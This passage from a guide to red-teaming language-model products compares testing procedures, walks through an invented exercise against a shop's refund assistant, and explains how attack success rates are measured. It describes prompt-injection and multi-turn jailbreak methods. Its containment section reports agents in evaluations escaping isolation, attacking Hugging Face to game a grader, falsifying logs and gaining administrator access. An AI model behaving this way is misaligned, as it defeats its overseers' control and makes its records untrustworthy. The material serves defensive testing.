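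Two government bodies have published their own procedures. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has fifteen steps in three groups: preparation, attacks, and reporting and improvement. The institute used what it learned from red teaming systems that use retrieval to revise the guide. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the UK's online-safety regulator, Ofcom, has four phases. It is a discussion paper, not formal guidance, and draws on interviews with experts and companies, a literature review and Ofcom's own participation in exercises.

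The table lists them beside OWASP's two documents. Each number is the item's position in its own procedure, and a dash means the procedure has no separate step for that work.

| Work | 2025 guide: eleven activities | 2026 manual: eight phases | Japanese guide: fifteen steps | Ofcom: four phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to test and find a budget | – | – | Launch the team (1), allocate budget and resources (2) | – |
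| Set goals and scope | Scoping and targeting (1) | Planning and scoping (1) | Planning (3) | Planning (1) |
| Prepare people, tools and schedule | Resources (2), scheduling (3) | Planning and scoping (1) | Resources (2), schedule (3), test environment (4), escalation (5) | Planning (1) |
| Study the target and write scenarios | – | Reconnaissance (2), surface mapping (3) | Study of the system (3), risk scenarios (6), attack scenarios (7) | Planning (1) |
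| Attack | Execution (4) | Exploitation (4) | Attacks (8), records (9), work after the attacks (10) | Running the evaluation (2) |
| See whether an attack lasts or spreads | – | Persistence and escalation (5) | – | – |
| Analyse the results | – | Impact (6), evaluation (7) | Analysis (11) | Analysis (3) |
| Report | Report (5), debrief (6), corrections (7) | Reporting (7) | Draft and review (12), final report (13) | Possible publication (4) |
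| Fix the problems | Hand over to risk managers (8) | Remediation (8) | Improvement plans (14) | Acting on results (4) |
| Test again | Retest (10), retest report (11) | Regression tests (8) | Follow-up (15) | Ideas for further tests (4) |
| Review the exercise itself | Postmortem (9) | – | – | – |

All four procedures include planning, attacking, some form of reporting and a response to the results. They differ most at the beginning and end. The Japanese guide is the only one that starts before anyone has agreed to test, with separate steps for the decision and the budget. Only in the 2025 list do testers review their own methods afterwards, but it has no separate activity for analysis between running the tests and reporting the results.

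Some of these gaps matter more than others. A team testing a translation tool that stores nothing and takes no actions can skip the persistence phase with little loss, because an attack has little chance to persist. If the team skips it for an agent with a memory, it could miss the most serious finding. A postmortem takes only an hour or two, so every procedure should probably include one.

The response to the results deserves more planning than any of the four lists suggests. Experts told Ofcom that companies can struggle to add safeguards for the weaknesses they discover, and that some skip this stage because they are eager to launch. OpenAI, by contrast, limited the release of Voice Engine, which creates synthetic speech, after small-scale tests showed a high risk of misuse. A company is more likely to act on the results if, before testing starts, it has set aside engineering time for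 repairs and agreed what would delay a launch.

In the attack step of the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, testers try individual prompts first, then build full attack procedures, and only then attack the whole system. This order lets a team learn quickly which approaches look promising before it spends days on an elaborate scenario.

### Choosing what the testers know and how they work

With any of these procedures, the planners still have several choices to make, including how much to tell the testers. In black-box testing, the testers have only what an outsider would have, such as a customer account and a chat window. This suits a public chatbot and shows what a stranger could work out, but the testers may spend days guessing at things the owner could have told them. In grey-box testing, they get some inside knowledge, such as the system prompt or a diagram of the software.

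An assumed-breach test assumes that an attacker has already got in. For example, testers might receive read access to the database behind a document search, as if they had stolen a password, and try to reconstruct the documents from their embeddings. OWASP recommends considering grey-box or assumed-breach testing for systems deeply integrated into a business process, because much of the possible damage occurs in components behind the chat interface that a black-box tester may never reach.

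OWASP advises testers to investigate a model's internal structure, including its number of layers, through its public interface. A company that uses a commercial model usually can't learn these details, and would gain little if it could. Its testers will learn more from the list of tools the model can call.

Testers also have to choose between single-turn and multi-turn tests. In a single-turn test, the tester sends one message and judges the reply, so the test is easy to repeat and compare across versions. A multi-turn test builds up over a conversation. For example, NeuralTrust describes its own Echo Chamber attack, in which the tester keeps getting the model to refer back to its earlier replies until its safety filters weaken. OWASP advises running the two kinds of test separately.

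Long attacks are expensive to run, and one expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a weakness that takes more than 20 exchanges to expose, since ordinary users don't behave like that. That reasoning is sound for accidental harm but poor for fraud, because a criminal will type 20 messages to get $100. So single-turn tests are enough for a system that answers one question at a time, and for a quick check after each update, but a system that holds a conversation and controls something valuable needs both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

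The third choice is between people and software. People notice odd behaviour and follow it up. Ofcom cites ActiveFence, a safety company whose specialists in fields such as child safety and hate speech wrote over 20,000 prompts in seven languages, with native speakers supplying local context. But writing prompts by hand takes time. Anthropic needed eight months to collect nearly 40,000 from 324 crowdworkers.

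Software can produce large numbers of prompts much faster than people can. Perez and colleagues, whom Ofcom cites, found that prompts written by language models compared well with human ones for diversity and complexity. Automated tools are weaker at interpreting results, and they differ widely in how well they judge whether an attack worked. OWASP also warns that a model may pass most of a tool's tests and still fail others that the tool doesn't include.

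Most teams should combine manual and automated testing, using software to repeat and vary the attacks and people to investigate unexpected results and check the findings. Manual work suits a new product or a specialised harm, while automation suits repeated checks on something the team already understands. Some tests don't need the model. OWASP suggests that writing test cases for a content filter by hand may be quicker than coaxing a model into producing something for the filter to block.

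### What an exercise costs

No company publishes the full cost of an exercise, according to Ofcom, but some have disclosed parts of it.

| Developer | People | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, for Llama 2 | 350, including about 20 employees | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI, for GPT-4 | 50 outside experts | 10 to 40 hours each, over six months | About $100 an hour |
| Anthropic, for in-house models | 324 crowdworkers | Eight months | $15 to $20 an hour |
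| Google | Not disclosed | One and a half to three months per exercise | Not disclosed |

On these figures, OpenAI would have paid its experts $50,000 to $200,000 in total. The full cost would have been higher, because this excludes OpenAI's own staff, computing and repairs.

Ofcom uses a fictional case to show what a narrower exercise requires. A large social media service, used mostly by children, wants to add a chatbot that produces text and images, and tests it for content related to eating disorders. The service assigns its own employees and hires an outside specialist in child safety and eating disorders, possibly from a charity. It trains the team to handle distressing material and uses automated tools to review some of the output, so that the team sees less of that material.

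The team also has to agree on a definition of an eating disorder, collect examples of content that would and wouldn't count, and review the research on these harms. A budget that covers only the hours spent attacking would leave out this work. Ofcom's list of possible costs includes staff from engineering, legal, programme management, and trust and safety, as well as outside experts, computing and research.

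A company can also offer outside hackers a reward for each weakness they find, as Snap, the maker of Snapchat, did for its AI features. Snap gave the hackers about a hundred descriptions of prohibited images to try to produce. Ofcom quotes a member of Snap's safety team as saying that many of the hackers knew little about AI but got past the filters through creativity and persistence. Such rewards are good for finding examples but less useful for showing that a team has covered the whole scope, since hackers have no reason to record failed attacks.

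A small company needs far less than any of this. Ofcom says one person looking at a handful of harms can count as a red-team exercise. The shop's two testers work about 160 hours in total over ten days.

### Ten days with the shop's assistant

The shop's exercise might run as follows, with invented results.

The testers spend the first day planning. They target the five risks from the threat model and keep one afternoon free for open-ended exploration. They may attack only the copy of the product, which has made-up customers and a payment system that moves no real money. If an attack reaches the live site, they must stop and phone a named engineer. The employee who approves large refunds knows that a test is coming, but not which requests are part of it.

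On day two, one tester works as an outsider with only a customer account, while the other reads the system prompt and a diagram of the software. The outsider soon discovers that the assistant will tell anyone about its $100 limit. This harms nobody directly, but the Japan AI Safety Institute advises fixing such disclosures because attackers can use them to help carry out further attacks. In this case, a fraudster would know exactly how much to ask for.

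On day three, the testers map six routes an attacker could use: the chat window, the product reviews, the policy documents, the order records, the refund service and the screen where the employee approves large refunds. Dishonest staff are out of scope, so the testers mark editing policy documents as untested. They decide how many attempts to make through each of the other routes. Then they check that everything works normally. A valid $60 refund goes through, a $150 refund waits for the employee's approval, and the assistant refuses to discuss a stranger's order.

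The attacks take four days. The testers first send a $400 request to the refund service without going through the model. The service rejects it, so the limit doesn't depend on the model following its instructions. They then try to persuade the assistant to issue smaller refunds that the policy forbids. All 50 single-message attempts fail. When a tester builds up a false story over a dozen messages, the assistant issues the refund in 4 of 20 conversations.

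To test what honest customers would be told, the team uses a tool to reword common questions about returns in 300 ways, and someone from customer service reads the answers. Eleven answers look wrong. Nearly all of them concern sale items and come from an old policy document that nobody had removed.

The testers imitate the malicious reviewer by posting a review with a hidden instruction to show customers a link to a harmless page. They confirm that the review gets past moderation and that the assistant's search finds it. In 30 conversations about the reviewed product, the assistant shows the link twice.

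The remaining attacks are less successful. Neither customer account can reach the other's orders through the chat or by querying the order search directly. An automated run of several hundred provocations produces one mild swear word. The employee receives 20 improper refund requests, some marked urgent, and approves one.

On day eight, the team tests persistence and impact. The assistant keeps no memory between conversations, so the team has to repeat the false story each time. But the $100 limit applies to each refund rather than to a customer's total, so the team gets four $90 refunds in one conversation without the employee seeing any of them or an alert going off. Deleting the planted review doesn't take full effect until the next morning, because the search software keeps a stored copy until then.

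The testers now rate the findings. Forbidden refunds stay at the top because the losses have no obvious limit. Misstated policies rise to second place after the shop's lawyer confirms that customers could hold the shop to them. The risk of leaking an address moves down the list but stays on it, because a few days of failed attempts don't prove a leak is impossible.

The testers write the report on day nine and go through it with the shop's staff on day ten. The head of customer service spots that two of the eleven answers marked wrong were right, because the policy had changed a week earlier, so the testers correct the count to nine.

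Over the next two weeks, the engineers cap each customer's daily refunds, add an alert for repeated payments, remove the old policy, and make deleted reviews disappear from the search immediately. The testers then replay the attacks that worked. They also submit some honest refund requests, because a fix that stopped fraud by refusing everyone would also be a failure. The successful attacks are then added to the automated checks for each new version. In their postmortem, the testers agree that they spent too long trying to make the assistant swear and should have spent that time on longer conversations about refunds.

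## Guidelines and best practices, and the evidence for them

A team can follow every step of a procedure and still learn little, for instance because its members all think alike or because the manager who wants to launch the product also decides what they may test. Guides try to prevent this with general advice. The best-practices chapter of OWASP's 2025 guide has more than two dozen headings, and many of them are hard to disagree with or to check. It advises organisations to "involve experts from various domains" and to encourage "a culture of openness", and it says of resources that "the more, the merrier".

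Most of this advice concerns who is on the team, how independent it is, when it tests, what it may do, and how to protect the testers and everyone else. Some of it rests on repeated experience or interviews, some only on agreement among guide writers, and little on experiments. Guides should include the kind of support behind each piece of advice, because few organisations have the resources to follow all of it.

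### Microsoft's eight lessons

Microsoft's AI red team is the best-documented case of repeated experience. It dates from 2018 and had carried out more than 80 operations by the time Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons from them:

1. Understand what the system can do and where people will use it.
2. An attacker can break an AI system without advanced mathematics.
3. Red teaming is not the same as running a safety benchmark.
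4. Automation helps a team cover more of the possible risks.
5. The human part of the work is crucial.
6. Harms such as bias and offensive content are common but difficult to measure.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones.
8. The work of securing AI systems will never be complete.

The second lesson from Microsoft's testers is that simple attacks often work as well as, or better than, attacks that use a model's internal calculations to find an input that will defeat it. Much academic research studies the latter kind, which needs a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, something most commercial products don't give. For example, one model that accepts both text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the instructions were inside an image.

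In another case, a video-processing product had a weakness in an outdated version of a common software component rather than in the model. An attacker could have used a malicious video file to reach internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

Two more cases involve no attacker. In one, testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended self-harm, to see how a chatbot would respond. Microsoft is writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine because the testers needed help telling a risky reply from an acceptable one. In the other, the team tested an image generator for gender bias, using prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss that didn't give their gender. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the images by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content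 is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does.

The main suggestion in the last lesson is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain, since nobody can make a model impossible to break. Microsoft did this for its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of testing and repair.

All this is one company's experience. Microsoft has a permanent team that writes its own tools, and the testers chose which five cases to publish. They don't report how many operations found nothing serious, or compare their methods with any others on the same product. The lesson about simple attacks is probably the safest to apply elsewhere, because Bullwinkel and colleagues cite some outside support for it, a study of 100 web pages that had slipped past an AI phishing detector. The attackers had mostly used tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo.

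### Pressure from managers and late testing

Microsoft's red team finds problems, and product teams with their own resources fix them. Many red teams have much less support. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The interviewees included company staff, contractors, engineers who did red teaming on top of another job, and university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The interviews covered daily work, tools, colleagues and stress, and Ren et al. sorted the answers into recurring themes.

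Eleven participants described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. Fixing a serious flaw that late is expensive and delays the launch, so managers have a reason not to want one found. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the red team should let the blue team (the defenders) win. Another red team found that it could interrupt the sensors behind a weather-prediction system and the defenders had no way to repair the flaw. The team's managers were furious and ordered it to stop.

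The red teams were also small and junior. One government project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers, and another team consisted entirely of part-time interns. It is hard for people in that position to tell a product director to delay a launch.

Some organisations reduced red-teaming to a compliance check. One outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords and wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat any of the keywords. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would target the worst offender.

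Testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for flaws in that training, which made their attacks predictable.

Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development and doing more research on users. Their interviews are good evidence that managers weaken red teaming in these ways, but they don't show how often, because the participants were few and young, came from one country, and were recruited partly through other participants. Nobody has tested whether the recommendations help. Starting early makes findings easier to act on, but managers can press for good results early in development as easily as late. A guide therefore needs separate rules on when to test and on the red team's independence.

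OWASP says to start red teaming at the beginning of development and continue throughout. A guide for the shop's assistant could make this more specific: "The team tests the assistant before engineers connect it to the refund service, again at least four weeks before launch, and again after any change to the model, system prompt, tools or permissions." A reviewer could then check compliance by comparing the dates of the tests with the dates of the changes.

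On independence, OWASP recommends supplementing internal work with outside testers and audits to get a fresh view. This helps when internal testers' attacks are predictable, but it helps less with pressure, because the same manager may hire the outsiders. A stronger rule would be: "Someone who is not responsible for the launch date approves the scope and receives the full report at the same time as the product manager. The report lists every test that anyone asked the team to drop or cut short, with the name of the person who asked." Under this rule, the boss in the interviews could still have dropped a hint, but if the team had acted on it, the report would not have matched the approved scope.

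### Who should be on the team

OWASP quotes NIST's view that the quality of red-team results depends on the team's background and expertise, and that diverse teams with knowledge of the field can find flaws in the varied settings where people will use a system. Nearly every guide agrees, but the direct evidence is limited. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* reports interviews with 22 people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. Their disciplines affected whether they saw the job as open exploration or as sorting outputs into categories, and their ideas of risk often left out the particular users and the setting. A team's make-up therefore seems to affect what it looks for, but no one has yet tested whether mixed teams find more problems or more serious ones.

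Individual cases make the advice easier to believe. In a test OWASP describes, a tester asked a carmaker's Japanese chatbot in English about the legal blood alcohol limit for driving, and it answered from the laws of English-speaking countries. To find that mistake, a tester has to consider foreigners driving in Japan.

Language skills sometimes matter less than one might expect. When Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over well from English, the only language used in the later stages of training. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that less common languages need more study, so a team with a spare day might use it to test in the least common language its customers speak.

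Expert advice can't replace feedback from users. Ren and colleagues spoke to an engineer whose company had asked psychologists to advise on an AI therapy app. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound in themselves, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when they received them from an AI, and many were too impatient for the full versions, so the developers had to shorten them.

To make "involve experts from various domains" checkable for the shop's assistant, the guide could say:

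"Before testing starts, the plan names a security tester who has attacked a language-model product before, an employee who has handled returns for at least a year, and a fluent speaker of each language the shop sells in. Each of them writes at least ten test cases and reviews the results. Five customers who had no part in building the assistant also try to return something with its help, and the log records who did what."

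The numbers are a matter of judgement, and one person can fill several roles. The rule requires the people named to do some of the work, because a company can easily list an ethicist who never sees the product. A reviewer could use the plan and the log to check compliance in half an hour.

Checkable rules can limit what testers look for, though, and they don't ensure good tests. The keyword list in the Chinese government project kept the expert from looking for anything else, and ten dull test cases would satisfy the shop's rule. A guide should present such rules as a minimum and reserve some time for testers to follow their own ideas.

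### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are a written agreement about what testers may do, to which systems, and when they must stop. OWASP calls them the cornerstone of safe testing and lists what they should cover, including permissions, approved tools, data handling, escalation and emergency procedures. Organisations have to write the rules themselves, and the table shows what some rules might look like for the shop.

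| Subject | Rule | How a reviewer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The shop's owner agrees in writing before the first attack, and so does the AI company if its terms require it | The signatures are older than the first log entry |
| Customer data | Testers use made-up customers. They use real conversations only with consent and after removing names, and delete them 30 days after the final report | The consent records and a dated note of the deletion |
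| Isolation | The test copy cannot move money, send email or reach any internet address outside a short list | Before testing, someone tries an address that is not on the list and the connection fails |
| Stopping | Either tester or the engineer on call can stop the test alone. They must stop if real customer data appears or a live system responds | The plan gives their phone numbers, and the log shows one practice stop |
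| Restarting | The engineer on call approves a restart in writing, after finding the cause | The log has a cause and an approval for each restart |

Most of these rules exist because a successful attack is, by design, something the product's owner did not expect. A tester who has just found another customer's address will be tempted to see how many more there are. Agreeing on a stopping point beforehand is easier than arguing about it in the middle of an attack. Support for the rules comes mainly from long practice in conventional security testing, but the rules on isolation and stopping now have more direct evidence.

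### Containment and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws by giving tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents separate from one another and off the open internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

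Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in each target. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They expected a program to check their methods as well as their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face to find out how that program worked. Their written reasoning shows that they joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. But OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not check their methods, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

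OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains why it took so long to stop the agents. Neither the safeguards on OpenAI's public products nor the monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble were running during the evaluation. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the message board. They made some repairs, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI began stopping the runs on July 19, about a week after the break-in.

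OpenAI later measured how much the missing safeguards might have helped. Adding the instructions and surrounding software of its public product could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. These comparisons are closer to experiments than most of the evidence for red-teaming advice. The monitoring result warrants some caution because OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from this incident.

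The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Nothing escaped, because the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, but they had not told the agents what was off limits. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

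The two incidents support several rules for any test that involves capable agents:

- Allow a connection to the internet or to other agents only if someone has justified it in writing. AISI now does this for internet access.
- Monitor the test while it runs, and decide beforehand who can stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.
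- Check that the tasks are solvable, and give agents an approved way to report one that isn't. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group.
- Keep the logs where the agents can't change them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.
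- Before restarting, remove whatever access the agents gained. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model, in a separate run, found a key left over from earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator access.

These tests used very capable models with some of their protections switched off, so they don't show how likely a shop's returns assistant is to do anything similar. The shop needs little more than the isolation rule in the table, unless its testers use their own agent to attack the assistant. The attacking agent has a difficult goal, permission to break things and perhaps no safety filters, so it needs tighter containment than the assistant it is testing.

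METR's investigation also shows how hard independence is to achieve. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that when editing the report, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. The researchers had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Readers can weigh these limits because METR disclosed them. A guide could require any outside test to disclose who paid, who set the scope and who could change the report.

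### Care for testers

Red teamers may spend hours reading violent or sexual material, and they often have to play the part of an abuser or extremist to produce it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that acting out harm carries risks that content moderators, who mostly review what others have made, do not face. They cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. Participants showed signs of stress although they knew nobody was being hurt, and the reaction was weaker but still present when the learner communicated only by text.

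That experiment did not involve red teamers, and the rest of the argument relies on comparisons with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators. At the end of 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* noted that there was little research on red teamers themselves. Pendse and colleagues report that Anthropic's testers felt positive about their tasks, while red teamers in another study described guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. The difference may be due to the material, the support or the participants.

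Most of the companies in the Chinese interviews offered no formal support. One instead moved the harm to other workers without reducing it. After men complained about testing for AI-generated pornography, managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to quit.

Microsoft advises letting testers step away when they need to and providing mental-health support. Pendse and colleagues also suggest routines for leaving a role after a session, as actors do, and more secure employment. Nobody has tested these measures on red teamers, but most are cheap enough to adopt on the existing evidence. A checkable rule would require teams to tell testers in writing what they may see before they agree to take part, and to let them drop a topic without giving a reason or losing pay. Teams that regularly work with disturbing material should also have paid time with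 a counsellor and keep a record of who handled which topics, so that a reviewer can see whether the worst topics always go to the same people.

Members of the public who help with testing need protection too. The therapy-app company arranged for a human counsellor to speak to any test user who showed signs of distress. The shop's testers need only the written warning and the right to stop, because their most offensive result was one mild swear word.

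## What an attack success rate measures

The shop's testers got a forbidden refund in 4 of 20 long conversations, which is an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%. They also made 50 single-message attempts to get one, and all failed, for an ASR of 0%. Pooling the two sets gives 4 successes in 70 attempts, or about 6%. All three rates are calculated correctly, but a manager who saw only one could badly misjudge how safe the assistant is.

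OWASP's 2025 guide defines attack success rate (ASR) as the percentage of adversarial inputs that "successfully exploit vulnerabilities or elicit undesired behavior". The definition doesn't specify how to count an input that fails fourteen times and then works.

### Attempts and goals

An attempt is a single run of an attack, and a goal is what the attacker wants from it, such as another customer's address. Testers can calculate a rate for either:

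- ASR per attempt = successful attempts ÷ all attempts
- ASR per goal = goals achieved at least once ÷ all goals tried

Suppose a team pursues 10 goals and makes 20 attempts at each. It achieves one goal 10 times, two goals once each and the other seven never. The rate per attempt is 12 in 200, or 6%, but the rate per goal is 3 in 10, or 30%.

Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading, because the published figures reflect the share of goals achieved rather than the share of attacks that succeed. A per-goal rate can only rise with more attempts, so it can't be interpreted without the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) write ASR@1 for the share of harmful requests that succeed on a single attempt, and ASR@N for the share that succeed at least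 once in N attempts. In the example above, 6% estimates ASR@1 and 30% estimates ASR@20. According to NeuralTrust, the July draft of OWASP's manual also listed "pass@k" among its metrics. The name comes from code generation, where it means the chance that at least one of k programs works, and it is calculated the same way as ASR@N.

A reader also needs to know the goals, the attacker, the system's settings and the rule for success, because changing any of them can greatly change the rate.

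VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment, an attack success rate of 0%. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised the rate to 78.6%. Extra safeguards cut the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. Someone could truthfully quote any of these four figures as the model's attack success rate.

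The choice of attacker matters just as much. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested whether attackers could hijack agents built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new version resisted old attacks much better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose sharply when red teamers wrote attacks specifically for it. The rule for counting an attack as successful has a smaller but not negligible effect. When Feng and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts per request against a small Llama model, the success rate was 98% according to one automated judge and 88% according to another.

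A usable report therefore needs a full sentence rather than a percentage. For the shop, it might be: "An attacker with a customer account and no inside knowledge had 20 attempts at each of 10 goals and achieved 3 of the goals at least once, against the launch version with all filters on, where success means the payment records show a forbidden refund." Developers don't always report this much detail. VentureBeat compared what four of them disclosed about prompt injection in 2026. Anthropic gave rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, OpenAI gave a single score, Meta didn't show the effect of repeated attempts, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

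### The effect of trying again

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 2% chance per attempt, an attacker has about a 26% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts and an 87% chance within 100.

This assumes that every prompt has the same chance of working. If half the prompts in a test never work and the other half work 4% of the time, the average is still 2%, but the rates soon diverge.

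| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt works 2% of the time | Half never work, half work 4% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 15 | 26% | 23% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

A team that measured only single attempts could not tell these two products apart. In the second product, retrying never raises an attacker's success rate above 50%, and the developers can focus on what the vulnerable half have in common.

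Real results look more like the uneven case. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong injections against that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance, the formula would predict about 38% within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The observed rates are lower, evidently because some attacks were much less likely to succeed than others.

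OWASP recommends repeating each prompt because a model's output varies. It suggests setting a threshold, such as flagging a prompt as potentially vulnerable if it triggers a bad response after 15 attempts. Repetition is good advice, since repeating attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80% in the US government's tests, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

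But the 15-attempt rule often misses prompts that work only occasionally. A prompt that works 2% of the time has a 26% chance of being flagged, so two teams running the same test on it would disagree about 39% of the time. Fifteen attempts give a 95% chance of catching a prompt only if it works at least 18% of the time. For a prompt that works 2% of the time, the same chance requires 149 attempts. In the table's uneven case, testers would flag 23% of the prompts although 50% of them can succeed. An unflagged prompt may therefore still succeed, and a flag alone doesn't show whether a prompt worked once or twelve times.

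OWASP offered the number only as an illustration, and a guide could improve on it by telling testers to record how many attempts succeed for each prompt and to base the number of attempts on the threat model. If the shop locks an account after five suspicious refund requests, five attempts per account is a sensible starting point, but testers should also ask how many accounts a fraudster can open.

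A team that has made more attempts than it wants to report can use them to estimate the success rate for a smaller number. If a prompt worked once in 50 attempts, a random 15 of those attempts would include the success 30% of the time, so the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts is 30%.

Going the other way, from a small test to a determined attacker, requires a model of how the prompts differ. Feng and colleagues make n attempts at each harmful request, count the successes, and fit a curve called a Beta distribution to describe how the chance of success varies between requests. They then extrapolate to a larger number of attempts, N:

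ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

The number α, taken from the fitted curve, is small when many requests have almost no chance of succeeding, and the success rate then climbs slowly with more attempts. For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts about 80% within 1,000. One sentence in the paper reverses the relationship between α and these hard requests, but the formula is clear.

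The test covered 159 harmful requests, three ways of attacking, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed rate as its true chance of success, was off by 12 points. It predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, but many such requests did.

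In the experiment, the number of attempts also affected which attack worked better. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write attacks, but was doing better by the fifteenth.

Teams should be careful about extrapolating much further than the paper did. The formula always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a product in which some attacks are impossible. The fitted curve also describes only one set of requests, one attack method, one model and one judge, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge.

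### How much a small test can prove

Another 20 conversations with the shop's assistant might have produced two forbidden refunds, or seven. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. For 4 successes in 20, the standard Wilson method gives an interval of about 8% to 42%. With 200 conversations, the same 20% rate would give 15% to 26%.

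At a 42% success rate, a fraudster would need between two and three conversations on average to get a refund, compared with about twelve at 8%.

Testers most often overstate their results when no attack has succeeded. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time. The chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So a team that sees no success in 300 attempts can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this upper limit. For the shop's 50 failed single-message attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%.

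The same arithmetic applies to published results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario is one independent trial, the true rate could still be about 2.3%. In Gray Swan's more general injection test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for an earlier model. These results show real progress, but the zero rate covers only the 129 scenarios tested, not every web page the model will read.

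These calculations assume that the trials are independent, and repeated runs of one prompt are not. Suppose one in ten prompts always defeats a product and the rest never do. If a team picks 10 prompts at random and runs each 30 times, there is a 35% chance that none of them works, and the team will see 300 failures although the true rate is 10%. The team has run only ten independent trials, and ten trials without a success rule out only rates above about 26%.

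Rewording a prompt has the same problem in a milder form. The shop's tool sent 300 versions of a question about returns, but nearly all the wrong answers came from one old policy document, so the test covered far fewer than 300 separate weaknesses.

Repeating a prompt still shows how reliably that particular attack works, which an engineer needs to know before checking a repair. To learn how many other attacks might work, the team needs new prompts. When a test has both, the team can calculate one rate for each prompt and base the interval on the number of prompts rather than the number of attempts.

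A confidence interval for an attack success rate doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, made this point when discussing 6,000 failed attempts. By the rule of three, 6,000 independent failures would put the success rate below 0.05%, but only for attackers like those who took part. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

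### When two rates can be compared

Companies often use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that a fix has worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova and colleagues argue that these rates often can't support such claims, even when the sample is large enough.

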